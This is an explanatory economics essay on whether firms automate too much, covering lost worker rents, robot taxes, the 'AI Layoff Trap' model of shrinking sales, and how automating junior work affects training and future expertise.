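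### How much of the productivity gain was lost

To measure these losses, Acemoglu and Restrepo divide US workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the US. They estimate the share of each group's tasks that firms automated between 1980 and 2016. The estimate depends on which industries employed the group in 1980, how much of its work was routine, and how far robots, software and specialized machinery reduced labor's share of income in those industries.

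The first test for lost rents uses the spread of wages within each group. The lowest-paid members probably earned no rents, so any fall in their pay reflects lower demand for the whole group. Better-paid members should be hit by that lower demand and also lose their rents. For every 10 percentage points of tasks that a group lost to automation, wages fell by about 16 percent in the lower part of the group and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. This pattern implies that automated jobs paid about 37 percent more than the workers could earn elsewhere, or 28 percent more after an adjustment for working conditions based on a 1977 survey.

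Acemoglu and Restrepo then check whether the groups most exposed to automation moved out of jobs that appear to pay rents. The implied rent is 39 percent when they identify such jobs by pay differences between industries and occupations, 20 percent when they use the pay workers lose after a layoff, and 28 and 45 percent when they use two measures based on how rarely people quit. Their central estimate is 35 percent.

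Suppose a group's average job pays 100 and the automated jobs pay 135. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines cut the cost of a task by 30 percent, so the firm saves 40.5 on each automated job. The worker loses the extra 35, which leaves a net gain of 5.5, or about 14 percent of the firm's saving. The result is similar in their full model, where displaced workers also compete with other groups for jobs. Cost savings from automation raised US productivity by 3 percent over the whole period, but the lost rents offset about 90 percent of that gain.

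The result is sensitive to the size of the rents, as the table shows.

| Rent in automated jobs | Share of productivity gain lost | Net effect on productivity, 1980–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | +1.3% |
| 35% | 90% | +0.3% |
| 50% | more than 100% | −0.47% |

The 20 percent estimate deserves particular weight because it compares the same people before and after a layoff, while the pay differences behind the 39 percent estimate might partly reflect differences in ability. Acemoglu and Restrepo's range of 60 to 90 percent covers both the 20 percent estimate and their central estimate, and its lower end seems at least as credible as its upper end.

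The assumed cost saving matters just as much. The 30 percent figure comes from industrial robots, and Acemoglu and Restrepo apply it to every industry because they lack data on other technologies. If machines cut costs by 50 percent, the firm in the example would save 67.5, and the lost rents would offset only about half of that. With a 20 percent cut, the firm would save 27 and society would lose a net 8. The paper's November 2025 version was still a working paper and had not been peer reviewed.

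The estimate that 90 percent of the gain was lost compares the total gain with the total loss. It doesn't mean that 90 percent of automation was a mistake, or show how many machines a well-informed planner would have rejected. Some machines may have saved far more than the workers lost, while others wasted resources.

### What the optimal robot tax suggests about the size of the problem

Other economists have calculated the best tax on robots in models where the only problem with automation is that it increases inequality. Firms in these models automate the amount that maximizes total output, so a government that taxes robots gives up some output to help the workers whom automation hurts.

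Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, divide workers into routine workers, whom robots replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. The government would like to transfer money to routine workers, but it observes only people's incomes, not the kind of work they do. A non-routine worker with high hourly pay could work fewer hours, earn the same income as a routine worker, and collect the same benefits. A robot tax narrows the gap in hourly pay, which makes this less attractive and lets the government transfer more to routine workers.

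The best robot tax in Guerreiro and colleagues' model is 5.1 percent in the decade starting in 2018, 2.2 percent in the next, 0.6 percent in the one after that, and zero from then on. They estimate that the effective US tax rate on robots was 1.8 percent after the 2017 tax law, so their model supports a higher rate than that until 2038 and a lower one afterward.

The tax is temporary because workers in the model choose an occupation before they start work and can't change it later. Helping older routine workers doesn't affect a choice they have already made, but promising to help future routine workers would draw young people into jobs that robots are taking over. The government therefore has to commit to being less generous to later generations. That commitment may be hard to keep, since in every decade the government would be tempted to help current routine workers.

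Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, make fewer assumptions about how the economy works. They derive a formula for the best tax on robots in an economy that already taxes income, using evidence on how robots change wages across the income distribution. Some of that evidence comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007. MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?* reports that the resulting tax is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises.

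Taxes this small would stop only automation that barely saves money. A 3.7 percent tax would raise the price of the welder's replacement from 95 to about 98.5, and the firm would still buy it. A 7 percent tax, the peak in Beraja and Zorzi's model, would raise it to about 101.7, so the firm would keep the welder. But even with that tax, the firm would buy a machine that costs 90, although the purchase wastes 10.

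The tax would have to be 25 percent for the firm to reject every wasteful machine, because that would raise the price of the cheapest one from 80 to the welder's wage of 100. If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right about the size of rents, the distortion is several times larger than these robot taxes could correct. The low taxes don't contradict their estimate, because Guerreiro and colleagues and Costinot and Werning weren't trying to correct for rents. But the low taxes do suggest that inequality alone justifies only mild restraint in the economies these papers describe.

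A general robot tax is also a poor remedy for rents, because it applies to jobs that pay no rents too. Suppose another worker earns 100 and could earn 100 elsewhere, and a machine can do her job for 85. Automating the job would benefit society by 15. A 25 percent tax would raise the machine's price to about 106, so the firm would not buy it.

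## The AI Layoff Trap, a model in which layoffs shrink every firm's sales

Laid-off workers spend less, and most of the lost sales would have gone to firms other than the one that laid them off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model this effect in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026). Firms in the model automate past the point that maximizes their combined profits, so owners lose along with workers. In the models based on taxes, borrowing limits or worker rents, by contrast, excessive automation is profitable for the firms.

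### What a firm saves and what its rivals lose

The model has N identical firms in one sector, each with L tasks. A worker costs w per task and an AI system costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Each firm chooses α, the share of its tasks to automate. Integrating AI gets harder as a firm automates more, so once it has automated a share α, integrating the next task costs kα.

A displaced worker recovers a share η of her lost pay through a new job or benefits. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's products. Each automated task therefore reduces spending in the sector by

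ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms split the sector's sales equally, so a firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving s but bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. Its profit is

Π₀ + L × (sα − ℓᾱ − kα²/2)

where Π₀ is its profit if nobody automates and ᾱ is the average share of tasks automated across all firms.

When one firm raises its automation rate α, the average rate ᾱ rises by only 1/N as much. The next task therefore adds s − ℓ/N − kα to the firm's profit, and the firm stops automating when this reaches zero, at α = (s − ℓ/N)/k. If all the firms raised α together, ᾱ would rise by the full amount, and the next task would add only s − ℓ − kα to each firm's profit. Joint profit is highest when this reaches zero, at α = (s − ℓ)/k. Each firm's chosen rate exceeds this one by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, as long as both rates lie between 0 and 100 percent.

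Rivals' layoffs reduce a firm's profit by the same amount whatever the firm itself does, so they don't change how much it gains from automating one more task. Automating up to (s − ℓ/N)/k is therefore a dominant strategy, the firm's best choice no matter what its rivals do. A manager who fully understands that layoffs shrink the whole industry's sales would still make the same choice.

### Profits and pay in a worked example

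Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with seven firms, a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.30 and k = 1. Workers spend half their income in the sector (λ = 0.5), and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay (η = 0.30). Automating a task saves the firm 0.70. It also reduces workers' income by 0.70, which lowers the sector's sales by 0.35, and the firm that automates bears one-seventh of that loss, or 0.05. Each firm therefore automates 65 percent of its tasks (0.70 − 0.05), although the firms' joint profit is highest when each automates 35 percent (0.70 − 0.35).

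The table applies the paper's formulas to one unit of tasks per firm, with 10 in spending that doesn't depend on the sector's wages. Workers' income includes what displaced workers recover.

| Share of tasks automated | Profit per firm | Workers' income per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| 35% (highest joint profit) | 0.990 | 0.755 |
| 65% (what firms choose) | 0.945 | 0.545 |

Raising automation from 35 to 65 percent lowers profits by 4.5 percent and workers' income by 28 percent. Firms still earn slightly more than if none of them had automated, but they lose almost three quarters of the gain they would have had at 35 percent. Each firm would gain 0.045 if all seven cut back to 35 percent, but a firm that cut back alone would lose 0.045, because it would give up savings while its rivals' layoffs continued to shrink its sales.

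The joint-profit benchmark gives no weight to workers. In this example, the first task that firms automate brings owners 0.35 and costs workers 0.70, so anyone who values a dollar to workers more than half as much as a dollar to owners would allow no automation.

That conclusion depends heavily on assuming that displaced workers lose 70 percent of their pay. If they instead lost 15 percent permanently, as Acemoglu and colleagues assume, firms would automate 69 percent of tasks, while automating 62.5 percent would maximize their joint profit. The excess would then cost each firm about 0.002 instead of 0.045, because the cost grows with the square of the wedge. Workers lose more pay while they are unemployed, so the 70 percent example may fit a short, severe wave of layoffs better than the long run.

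### Why competition and better AI widen the wedge

A monopolist bears all the lost sales that its layoffs cause, so in the example it automates 35 percent of tasks, the rate that maximizes profits. When there are more firms, each bears a smaller share of the lost sales its layoffs cause, so it automates more. Two firms would each automate 52.5 percent of tasks, and as the number of firms grows, the rate approaches 70 percent, twice the monopolist's rate. This is a weak argument for mergers, because the model leaves out the higher prices that make monopolies harmful.

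The outcome is worst when AI saves little and is easy to integrate. Suppose AI costs 0.80 instead of 0.30 and integration costs nothing. Each automated task saves the firm 0.20, but costs it 0.05 in sales and costs its rivals a combined 0.30. Every firm gains 0.15 per task by automating, so all of them automate everything, and each ends up 0.15 per task worse off than if none had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm's best choice leaves all of them worse off. So-so automation does the most damage in this model too, but here it does so by reducing sales.

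Cheaper AI raises the automation rate that firms choose and the rate that would be best for them jointly by the same amount. If the savings are large enough, both rates reach 100 percent, so the gap between them disappears and replacing every worker maximizes joint profit. The remaining problem is how to distribute the gains.

AI that produces more per task than a worker gives each firm another reason to automate, because a firm that automates more than its rivals takes sales from them. But when all the firms do this, none of them gains market share. They automate more while the automation rate that maximizes their joint profit stays the same, so the wedge between the two rates widens. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that their measure of welfare counts money, so it misses the benefit to consumers of getting more goods for each dollar.

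If displaced workers end up better paid, η is greater than 1 and ℓ is negative, because each layoff increases spending. A firm receives only a seventh of the extra sales and therefore automates too little. For example, if displaced workers earned 20 percent more, firms would automate 71 percent of tasks, while joint profit would be highest at 80 percent. The right policy would then be to subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that building data centers and power plants is creating some well-paid jobs, but they think this case is less likely because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses.

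### Which policies change the decision

In this model, a policy can reduce excess automation only if it changes how much a firm gains from automating one more task or how much spending that automation eliminates. The table shows the effects of several policies in the seven-firm example.

| Policy | Share that firms automate | Share with highest joint profit | Wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
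| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Retraining that raises η from 0.30 to 0.60 | 67% | 50% | 17 points |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% | 26 points |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% | none |

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they have a job. It raises sales by a fixed amount, so a firm earns more whether or not it automates, and it gains just as much as before from replacing a worker. A universal basic income could also make the problem worse by attracting new firms to the sector. Payments that go only to displaced workers are different, because they raise η.

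A tax on profits takes the same share of profit at every level of automation, so the level that gives the highest profit before tax also gives the highest profit after tax.

Retraining narrows the wedge by making layoffs less harmful. It doesn't reduce layoffs. In the example, firms automate slightly more because they lose fewer sales. Retraining would remove the wedge only if displaced workers recovered all their lost pay.

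Giving workers a share of profits returns some of the savings to the sector as spending, but workers spend only half of their share there. Firms also wouldn't share profits voluntarily, since each would get back only about 7 cents in sales for every dollar it gave away.

An agreement among firms to automate less would be hard to sustain. If four of the seven firms agreed to maximize their combined profit, they would each automate 50 percent of their tasks while the other three stayed at 65 percent. But each member would gain by breaking the agreement, and the others would struggle to notice because they can't see inside one another's operations. Bargaining between a firm and its own workers doesn't solve the problem either, because it leaves out the rival firms that lose sales.

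A tax on each automated task works because it charges the firm for the sales its rivals lose. The correct rate is ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.30 in the example, which would double the cost of using AI. If displaced workers lost only 15 percent of their pay, the tax would be 0.064, or about a fifth of the cost of AI. Costinot and Werning, and Guerreiro and colleagues, derive robot taxes of a few percent at most.

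Owners gain from the tax only if they get much of the revenue back. At 35 percent automation, each firm would pay 0.105 in tax and keep a profit of 0.885, less than the 0.945 it earns without the tax. To leave owners no worse off, the government would have to return more than half of the revenue to them, in payments that don't depend on how much each firm automates, so it couldn't spend all of the revenue on displaced workers.

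The government would also need to know how many tasks each firm had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records, but Katz's objection applies here too, because those records may not show which tasks a program takes over. A tax in one country could also push firms to automate abroad.

The tax has to be permanent in this model unless displaced workers recover more of their pay over time, because firms would return to 65 percent as soon as it ended. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a temporary tax might be enough. Firms in that model choose between using AI to replace workers and using it to assist them, and the better choice can depend on what other firms do. A temporary tax on replacement could therefore move firms toward assisting workers, and they would have their own reasons to continue after it ended. No tax is justified if widespread replacement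 is best for society.

### Whether the lost spending returns

In the basic model, an AI system and a worker each produce one unit per task, so firms produce the same amount however much they automate. When spending falls, they sell the same goods at lower prices. In the example, the sector's sales are 12.64 at the automation rate that maximizes firms' combined profits and 11.91 at the rate firms choose, so prices are about 6 percent lower. Customers who still have their incomes benefit from the lower prices, so the firms' lost revenue is at least partly a transfer to them. Adding up profits and wages leaves out this benefit. The loss to society would be clearer if firms cut production and left people and equipment idle.

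The example also assumes that workers spend half their income on their own sector's products, a share that is far too high for most industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for the effect in three settings, including customer support, but laid-off support agents buy hardly any customer support. If workers spent 5 percent of their income on their own sector's products, firms would automate 69.5 percent of tasks, while joint profit would be highest if they automated 66.5 percent.

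Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one industry understates the problem, because layoffs in each industry also reduce sales in the others. This is a good reply if the model describes all firms that sell ordinary goods rather than a single industry. But at that scale, much of the money firms save on wages may return to them when other people spend it.

Some of the money saved by automating goes to the firms' owners. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas respond in an appendix that wealthy owners already have the ordinary goods they want, so they put extra income into luxuries or savings. A supermarket chain can't quickly switch to selling luxuries. Even if owners spent half their profits in the sector, firms in the example would automate 61 percent of tasks, because the last tasks they automate save too little after integration costs to replace the spending lost through layoffs.

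This explains how mass-market firms could lose, but it doesn't show that the whole economy loses, because spending on luxuries is income for the people who make them.

Firms' payments for AI also become income for other people, partly through investment in data centers. Little of this money seems to reach workers, according to a calculation by the economist Paul Krugman reported in The Irish Times' *The speed at which AI might reduce demand for labour could leave society on a knife edge* (2026). A $10 billion data center in Virginia will sustain about 100 jobs, compared with about 11,000 if it employed as many people per dollar of capital as the rest of the US economy. The article's figure of $700,000 of capital per worker implies about 14,000 jobs rather than 11,000, so its numbers are rough.

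A larger problem with the comparison is that the 100 jobs appear to be those at the finished data center, while much of the $10 billion goes to builders, chipmakers and equipment suppliers. Their employees and owners also have incomes to spend. The calculation does suggest that demand could weaken once construction slows, if few people work in the finished buildings.

Owners' savings can also finance investment. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which the growth from automation depends on how saving responds. In that model, households living hand to mouth suffer substantial losses, so automation can harm workers even when it produces growth.

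The most serious objection to the Layoff Trap is that falling interest rates would restore the lost spending. When income moves from workers to owners, who save more of it, the supply of savings rises, and interest rates fall until other people borrow and spend the extra savings. The effect of layoffs on sales is then a pecuniary externality, which doesn't justify a corrective tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this argument for an economy without frictions. They reply that the lost demand is a real loss if interest rates are already near zero and can't fall far enough, or if displaced workers can't borrow against future income.

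Under the first condition, the tax would be justified only at particular times, such as a deep recession in which the central bank has run out of room to cut rates. The second condition is more common, and Beraja and Zorzi's case for slower automation also rests on it. But their tax is meant only to make up for the missing loans, whereas the Layoff Trap's formula charges firms for all the sales their rivals lose, including sales that lower interest rates would restore. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't model interest rates, and they present this part of their reply as an argument about robustness, not a result.

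The model therefore gives good reason to think that firms will ignore the effect of their layoffs on other firms' sales. It gives less reason to think that the total loss is large, because that result depends on an economy-wide shortage of spending, which the model assumes.

### What the 2026 evidence shows

The clearest sign of a layoff trap would be falling profits in industries where many competing firms replace workers at the same time, whereas in standard models cost-cutting technology raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that a test would require faster and larger displacement than has happened so far, and that their result identifies a vulnerability in the economy and is not evidence of a current crisis.

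An analysis by the consultancy Oxford Economics, reported in January (Fortune, 2026), supports that caution. The firm argued that if AI were replacing people on a large scale, output per remaining worker should be growing faster. Productivity growth had generally not accelerated, and the firm concluded that most use of AI was still experimental. The analysis came too early to cover most of 2026, and productivity can lag behind the adoption of a new technology.

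Payroll data through 2026 show a narrower effect. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, presents figures for two occupations exposed to AI, including customer service representatives. Employment fell among young workers but held steady or grew among older ones. Young workers generally earn less, so their job losses would reduce total spending less than the same number of losses among older workers. The figures don't cover sales or profits, so they can't show whether layoffs have reduced demand.

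Economists also disagree about how many firms will make large cuts. Jack Dorsey laid off nearly half the workforce of Block, his financial technology company, in early 2026, and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Sahm (2026), in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible*, replied that Block had other options and isn't representative of the tens of millions of US businesses. She disputes the forecast, not the theory that layoffs reduce other firms' sales. But if she is right, the lost sales may be too small to notice.

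Forecasts of how many displaced workers will find new jobs vary just as widely. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models an economy in which finding a job takes time. In one possible long-run outcome, AI more than triples productivity but employment falls by 23 percent, with half of that loss in the first five years. In another, AI produces sustained growth with little effect on employment. A fall in employment as large as the first could reduce sales across the economy, especially if it happened faster than interest rates could adjust. In the second outcome, workers would lose little income, so the Layoff Trap would have little effect.

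## Automating entry-level work and the supply of future experts

Junior employees do routine work partly to learn. A bank trainee who assembles loan files, for example, gradually finds out which applicants tend to repay, and may later decide on loans herself. Much of what she learns is tacit knowledge, skill that is hard to write down and that people pick up by working with experienced colleagues. Software that assembles the files saves the bank her wages now, but may leave the banking industry with fewer capable loan officers in ten years.

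### How juniors pay for their training

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to pay for training in skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker once she has them. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains how professional firms get around this. Juniors accept low pay in return for learning, and before they can leave, their routine work covers the cost of teaching them. A law firm, for instance, can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for contract review by a first-year associate.

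Suppose a junior's routine work is worth 50 to a firm, which pays her 20 and spends 30 worth of a partner's time teaching her. The firm breaks even, and she gains skills that raise her future earnings by 100. If software can do the same work for 10, her work is worth only 10 to the firm, which would lose 20 by training her even if she worked for nothing. She would be willing to pay the firm that 20, but she has no savings, and a lender can't repossess her skills if she fails to repay. The firm therefore buys the software and closes the post, although the training would have cost 30 and raised her earnings by 100.

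Beraja and Zorzi's argument for slower automation also depends on workers being unable to borrow. In their model, the harm ends once displaced workers settle into new occupations, but when juniors miss out on training, the harm can continue because there are fewer experts to train the next generation.

### Fewer places with the best mentors

Ide (2026) argues in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that growth can slow even if every junior still finds a job. In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices learn by working for an expert and acquire exactly that expert's skill, so the next generation's skills depend on whom today's novices work for.

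Each project needs one expert and has N routine tasks. Machines do I of the tasks, and the expert hires N − I novices for the rest. There are as many novices as experts, so only the most skilled experts, a share 1/(N − I) of the total, can staff a project. If each project needs two novices, the top half of experts train all the novices and the other half produce nothing.

Suppose new software cuts the number of novices per project from 2 to 1.5. The top half of experts then employ three quarters of the novices, and the rest go to experts just below the middle, who previously couldn't attract any. Output rises immediately, because machines do the automated tasks better than novices and because more experts are running projects. But a quarter of the next generation learns from weaker mentors and will pass on weaker skills.

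In the long run, output grows each generation by a factor of (N − I)^θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. If they are only slightly ahead, θ is close to 0, and who trains whom matters little.

The best experts automate too much because novices can't pay them enough to keep training places open. Suppose a leading lawyer's trainee already works for almost nothing, and replacing her with software would earn the lawyer an extra 30. The trainee would then have to learn from a weaker lawyer, which would cost her 50 in future earnings, even after counting her higher starting pay there. She would pay 40 to stay, but she can't borrow the money. So the lawyer buys the software, which leaves the two of them 20 worse off in total.

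Ide measures welfare as the total income of current and future generations, with later income discounted, so whether automation lowers welfare depends on how heavily people discount the future. In one illustration, each project needs 1.7 novices before the new software and 1.2 afterward, machines are twice as productive as novices, and θ is 0.5. The paper's formulas imply that output jumps by 68 percent when firms adopt the software. If a generation lasts ten years, annual growth then slows from about 2.7 to 0.9 percent. After 30 years, output is roughly what it would have been without the software, and after 40 years it is 16 percent lower.

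If people value income a year from now at 96 percent of income today, as in the illustration, welfare falls by at least 17 percent. If they value it at 95 percent and machines cost almost nothing, welfare rises by about 7 percent. A government shouldn't base its decision to restrain automation on such a small change in a number it can't observe, so the model is better evidence that the harm is possible than that it is likely.

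### How much growth is at stake

Earlier drafts of Ide's paper estimated that automating between 5 and 30 percent of entry-level tasks would reduce annual growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points. The growth formula gives an approximate annual loss of

−(θ/T) × ln(1 − s)

where s is the share of novices' tasks that firms automate and T is the number of years in a generation. The logarithm term is 0.051 when s is 5 percent and 0.357 when s is 30 percent. The result matches the earlier estimate if θ/T is about 0.01, for example with a θ of 0.3 and a generation of 30 years. With the illustration's θ of 0.5 and ten-year generations, the loss would be five times as large, between about 0.26 and 1.8 points.

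The June 2026 version no longer gives the estimate in its abstract or introduction. It emphasizes instead that growth and welfare can fall even if junior employment does not. In the model, automation still raises output at first and can later slow growth by moving novices away from the best experts, but the size of that slowdown is much less certain.

Automating entry-level work could raise or lower growth if software also lets the best experts take on more projects. A partner who needs 1.5 juniors per case instead of 2 but handles 50 percent more cases would employ 2.25 juniors for every 2 she had before. Ide finds that growth rises if this effect is strong enough, or if technology creates new tasks for juniors. Ide thinks the early employment data fit displacement of juniors better, perhaps because AI doesn't yet save experts much time or because experts can supervise only so many people.

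AI might also do some of the teaching. In the slides *AI and the Future of Talent*, Garicano (2025) describes a study of 5,179 customer support agents in which an AI assistant raised novices' productivity by 34 percent and helped them learn faster. Garicano attributes this to the assistant spreading the best agents' tacit knowledge to everyone else. If AI can do this in other occupations, a novice loses less by working for a weaker mentor. But the study doesn't show that AI can teach broader skills than answering customers well, such as running a law practice.

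### When training still pays

Firms may keep training juniors if AI makes fully trained people much more productive. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, measure this with an expertise leverage ratio, the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.718), training juniors is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

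This constant also appears in Garicano and Rayo's earlier paper on apprenticeships, *Relational knowledge transfers* (2017). They found that a firm profits most when it first teaches a novice, for free, just enough to produce 1/e, or about 37 percent, of a fully trained worker's output. The novice then earns the rest of her training through work.

A simplified version of the model shows where the 37 percent comes from. In this version, a fully trained worker produces 1 a year, the annual interest rate is r, and a trainee is unpaid until her training ends after T years. She can leave at any time and earn what her current skill produces, so to keep her, the firm has to hold back enough knowledge that finishing is always worth the wait. With t years left, full skill is worth e^(−rt) of its final value to her, so the firm can let her current skill rise to that fraction of full skill but no higher.

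Her output therefore grows at the rate r. The firm discounts it at the same rate, so every year of training is worth the same amount in today's money, e^(−rT), and the firm's total profit is T × e^(−rT). A longer apprenticeship gives the firm more years of her work, but she has to start with less skill. Profit is highest when T equals 1/r, or ten years at an interest rate of 10 percent. Her starting skill is then 1/e.

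Suppose that AI does everything below some level of skill at almost no cost. If that level is under 37 percent of a graduate's output, nothing changes, because the firm was already teaching that much without getting work in return. If the level is higher, the firm has to teach more before the trainee is of any use, and it has less knowledge left to exchange for her work. The table shows the effect in the simplified version when a graduate's output stays the same.

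| Expertise leverage ratio | Years of training at 10% interest | Firm's profit from a trainee (before AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.718 or more | 10.0 | 100 |
| 2.0 | 6.9 | 94 |
| 1.5 | 4.1 | 73 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 41 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 24 |

Profit falls slowly at first, then quickly. If recruiting and setting up a trainee costs half the original profit, the firm stops hiring trainees once the ratio drops below about 1.26. Garicano also warns that the risk of collapse is greatest when these costs are high.

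Training can become more profitable even when the ratio is below e, because AI may also raise what graduates produce. Suppose AI doubles a graduate's output, and on its own produces as much as a graduate did before. The ratio is 2, but in the simplified version the firm earns 88 percent more from each trainee than before AI. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes this as a race between the floor, which is what AI can do alone, and the ceiling, which is what a trained person can do with it. Whether a firm is near the threshold also depends on how it measures the ratio. In an earlier abstract, Garicano and Rayo divided the value of a graduate using AI by the output of AI alone, which may give a different number.

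Shorter training may even be an improvement if firms still offer it. Firms stretch out apprenticeships to get more low-paid work from trainees, and in the simplified version of the model, teaching everything at once would be most efficient. With a ratio of 1.5, a trainee reaches full productivity after about four years instead of ten.

If the ratio is above e, firms will still find training profitable, but they may not train as many people as society needs. Ide's concern could also still hold, because every firm could keep training juniors while the best experts took on fewer of them.

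If training did collapse, firms could also lose control of the decisions they had delegated. Garicano raises the possibility that AI systems will be powerful but too few people will be able to direct, evaluate and override them. For example, a bank that no longer trains juniors might keep the right to overrule its lending software but have nobody who can spot a bad decision once its experienced loan officers retire.

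### Skills that benefit a whole industry

In Ide's model, the problem would disappear if juniors could borrow to pay for their places. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, identifies a different problem, which cheap loans to individuals wouldn't solve. In its model, workers learn from the tasks that people still do across the industry. Each firm is too small for its own automation to affect how much they learn, so it ignores the effect. A worker can't solve the problem by accepting lower pay either, because no single pay cut is large enough to change a firm's decision.

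The four economists call this a pecuniary externality because it works through future wages and career choices rather than through a direct spillover of knowledge. They point out that Garicano and Rayo's model has no externality, because the only question in it is whether a firm and a trainee both gain from the arrangement.

A simplified version of their model shows how much learning can matter. If beginners replace the share χ of workers who leave each year, and the skill of those who stay grows at a rate φ, average skill settles at χ/(χ − φ) times a beginner's skill. If 4 percent leave each year and the skill of the rest grows by 2 percent, the average worker is twice as skilled as a beginner. If automation halves the range of tasks that people do, skill grows by only 1 percent a year, and the average worker is a third more skilled than a beginner.

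Firms in the model can also use AI to help managers create new tasks, which gives juniors more to learn from. Without intervention, firms automate too many existing tasks and create too few new ones. The best policy in the model taxes the profits from automation and subsidizes the creation of new tasks at the same rate. A general tax on AI could backfire because it would discourage both uses. But to target them separately, tax authorities would have to tell the two uses apart, so Katz's objection to automation taxes applies here too.

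In the April 2026 paper, an industry where workers have a lot to learn on the job can end up with either much learning or little to none. Firms earn about the same profits either way, so workers bear almost all of the loss when learning is low, and firms have little reason to notice it. Cheaper AI increases learning where it is already high and pushes it toward zero where it is low.

Afrouzi and colleagues presented a version with somewhat different results in summer 2026. In it, firms automate too much only when AI is neither very expensive nor very cheap. When AI is cheap enough, even a planner who accounted for all the effects on learning would let machines do all the entry-level work. The end of junior jobs would therefore not prove that firms had automated too much, because human skill might no longer be worth the cost of producing it.

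### A loss that no policy can fix for everyone

Automating junior work can reduce long-run output even when every market works perfectly. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) assumes that workers can borrow freely and that firms pay them what their work is worth. Machines that replace juniors lower junior pay and raise the pay of senior workers, who now have more help.

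Suppose a career pays 40 in its first half and 60 in its second, and a machine can do the junior's work for 38. Under the model's wage formulas, juniors then earn 38 and seniors about 62. Total pay is almost unchanged, but more of it comes later. If people value a dollar in the second half of their career at 50 cents today, the career's value to a beginner falls from 70 to 69. A few people who would have entered it instead choose work that pays more at the start and needs no experience. They would have produced more over their lifetimes in the first career, so long-run output falls. When the machine saves a lot of money, the productivity gain outweighs this loss, so only so-so automation, which saves little, reduces output.

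Firms in this model automate too much, judged by long-run output. But no policy could make anyone better off without hurting someone else. Workers who are already senior when the machines arrive get higher senior pay without having had lower junior pay, and a tax on automating entry-level work would take that gain away.

Asriyan and colleagues also test the theory with US data on industrial robots. Industries where robots mostly took over junior tasks lost more employment than others, their workforces aged more, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened. In the calibrated model, robots raised total output, but so many people left the labor force that measured GDP hardly grew. These results suggest that automating junior tasks can change careers, at least in industries that use robots, but they don't show that AI is doing the same in offices.

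### What has happened to young workers

The best-known evidence on AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the largest US payroll provider to compare young and older workers in occupations with different exposure to AI. Ide reports that they found early-career employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to other jobs, with no such fall among senior workers. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. This doesn't mean that 19 percent of these jobs disappeared, because the gap would also widen if employment grew in other occupations.

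Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) used résumés and job postings to compare US firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that hadn't. Junior employment fell 9 percent at the adopters relative to the other firms, while senior employment didn't change. According to Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, most of the decline came from slower hiring rather than layoffs, and the adopters promoted more of their existing employees.

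Both studies control for several other trends, but neither could assign AI to firms or occupations at random. Firms that adopted AI early may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors. In Silicon Continent, Garicano mentions the business cycle and a correction after firms hired too many people in 2021. Firms that moved to remote work might also have hired fewer juniors even without AI, if juniors learn less from home. Ide cites a study of engineers at a large US company, which found that younger engineers received more feedback and later wrote better code when they sat near experienced colleagues.

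Some studies contradict the pessimistic ones. A US study by Johnston and Makridis (2025), cited by Ide, found gains in employment and wages for younger workers after AI spread, though Brynjolfsson and his coauthors think its data may not be detailed enough. In Brazil, AI appears to have displaced young workers in administrative jobs but helped those in production. In Denmark, chatbots spread widely and changed which tasks people did, but had little measurable effect on earnings. The US payroll gap is large and has persisted into 2026, but studies have not found the same effect on young workers everywhere.

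Even if AI clearly caused a fall in hiring, firms might still be training enough people. Professional firms hire far more juniors than they need as future partners. Silicon Continent gives the example of one partner supervising ten associates, most of whom can't become partners at the same firm. Such a firm could hire 19 percent fewer juniors and still fill every senior post. It would have fewer candidates to choose from, though, and other employers that rely on its former associates might run short.

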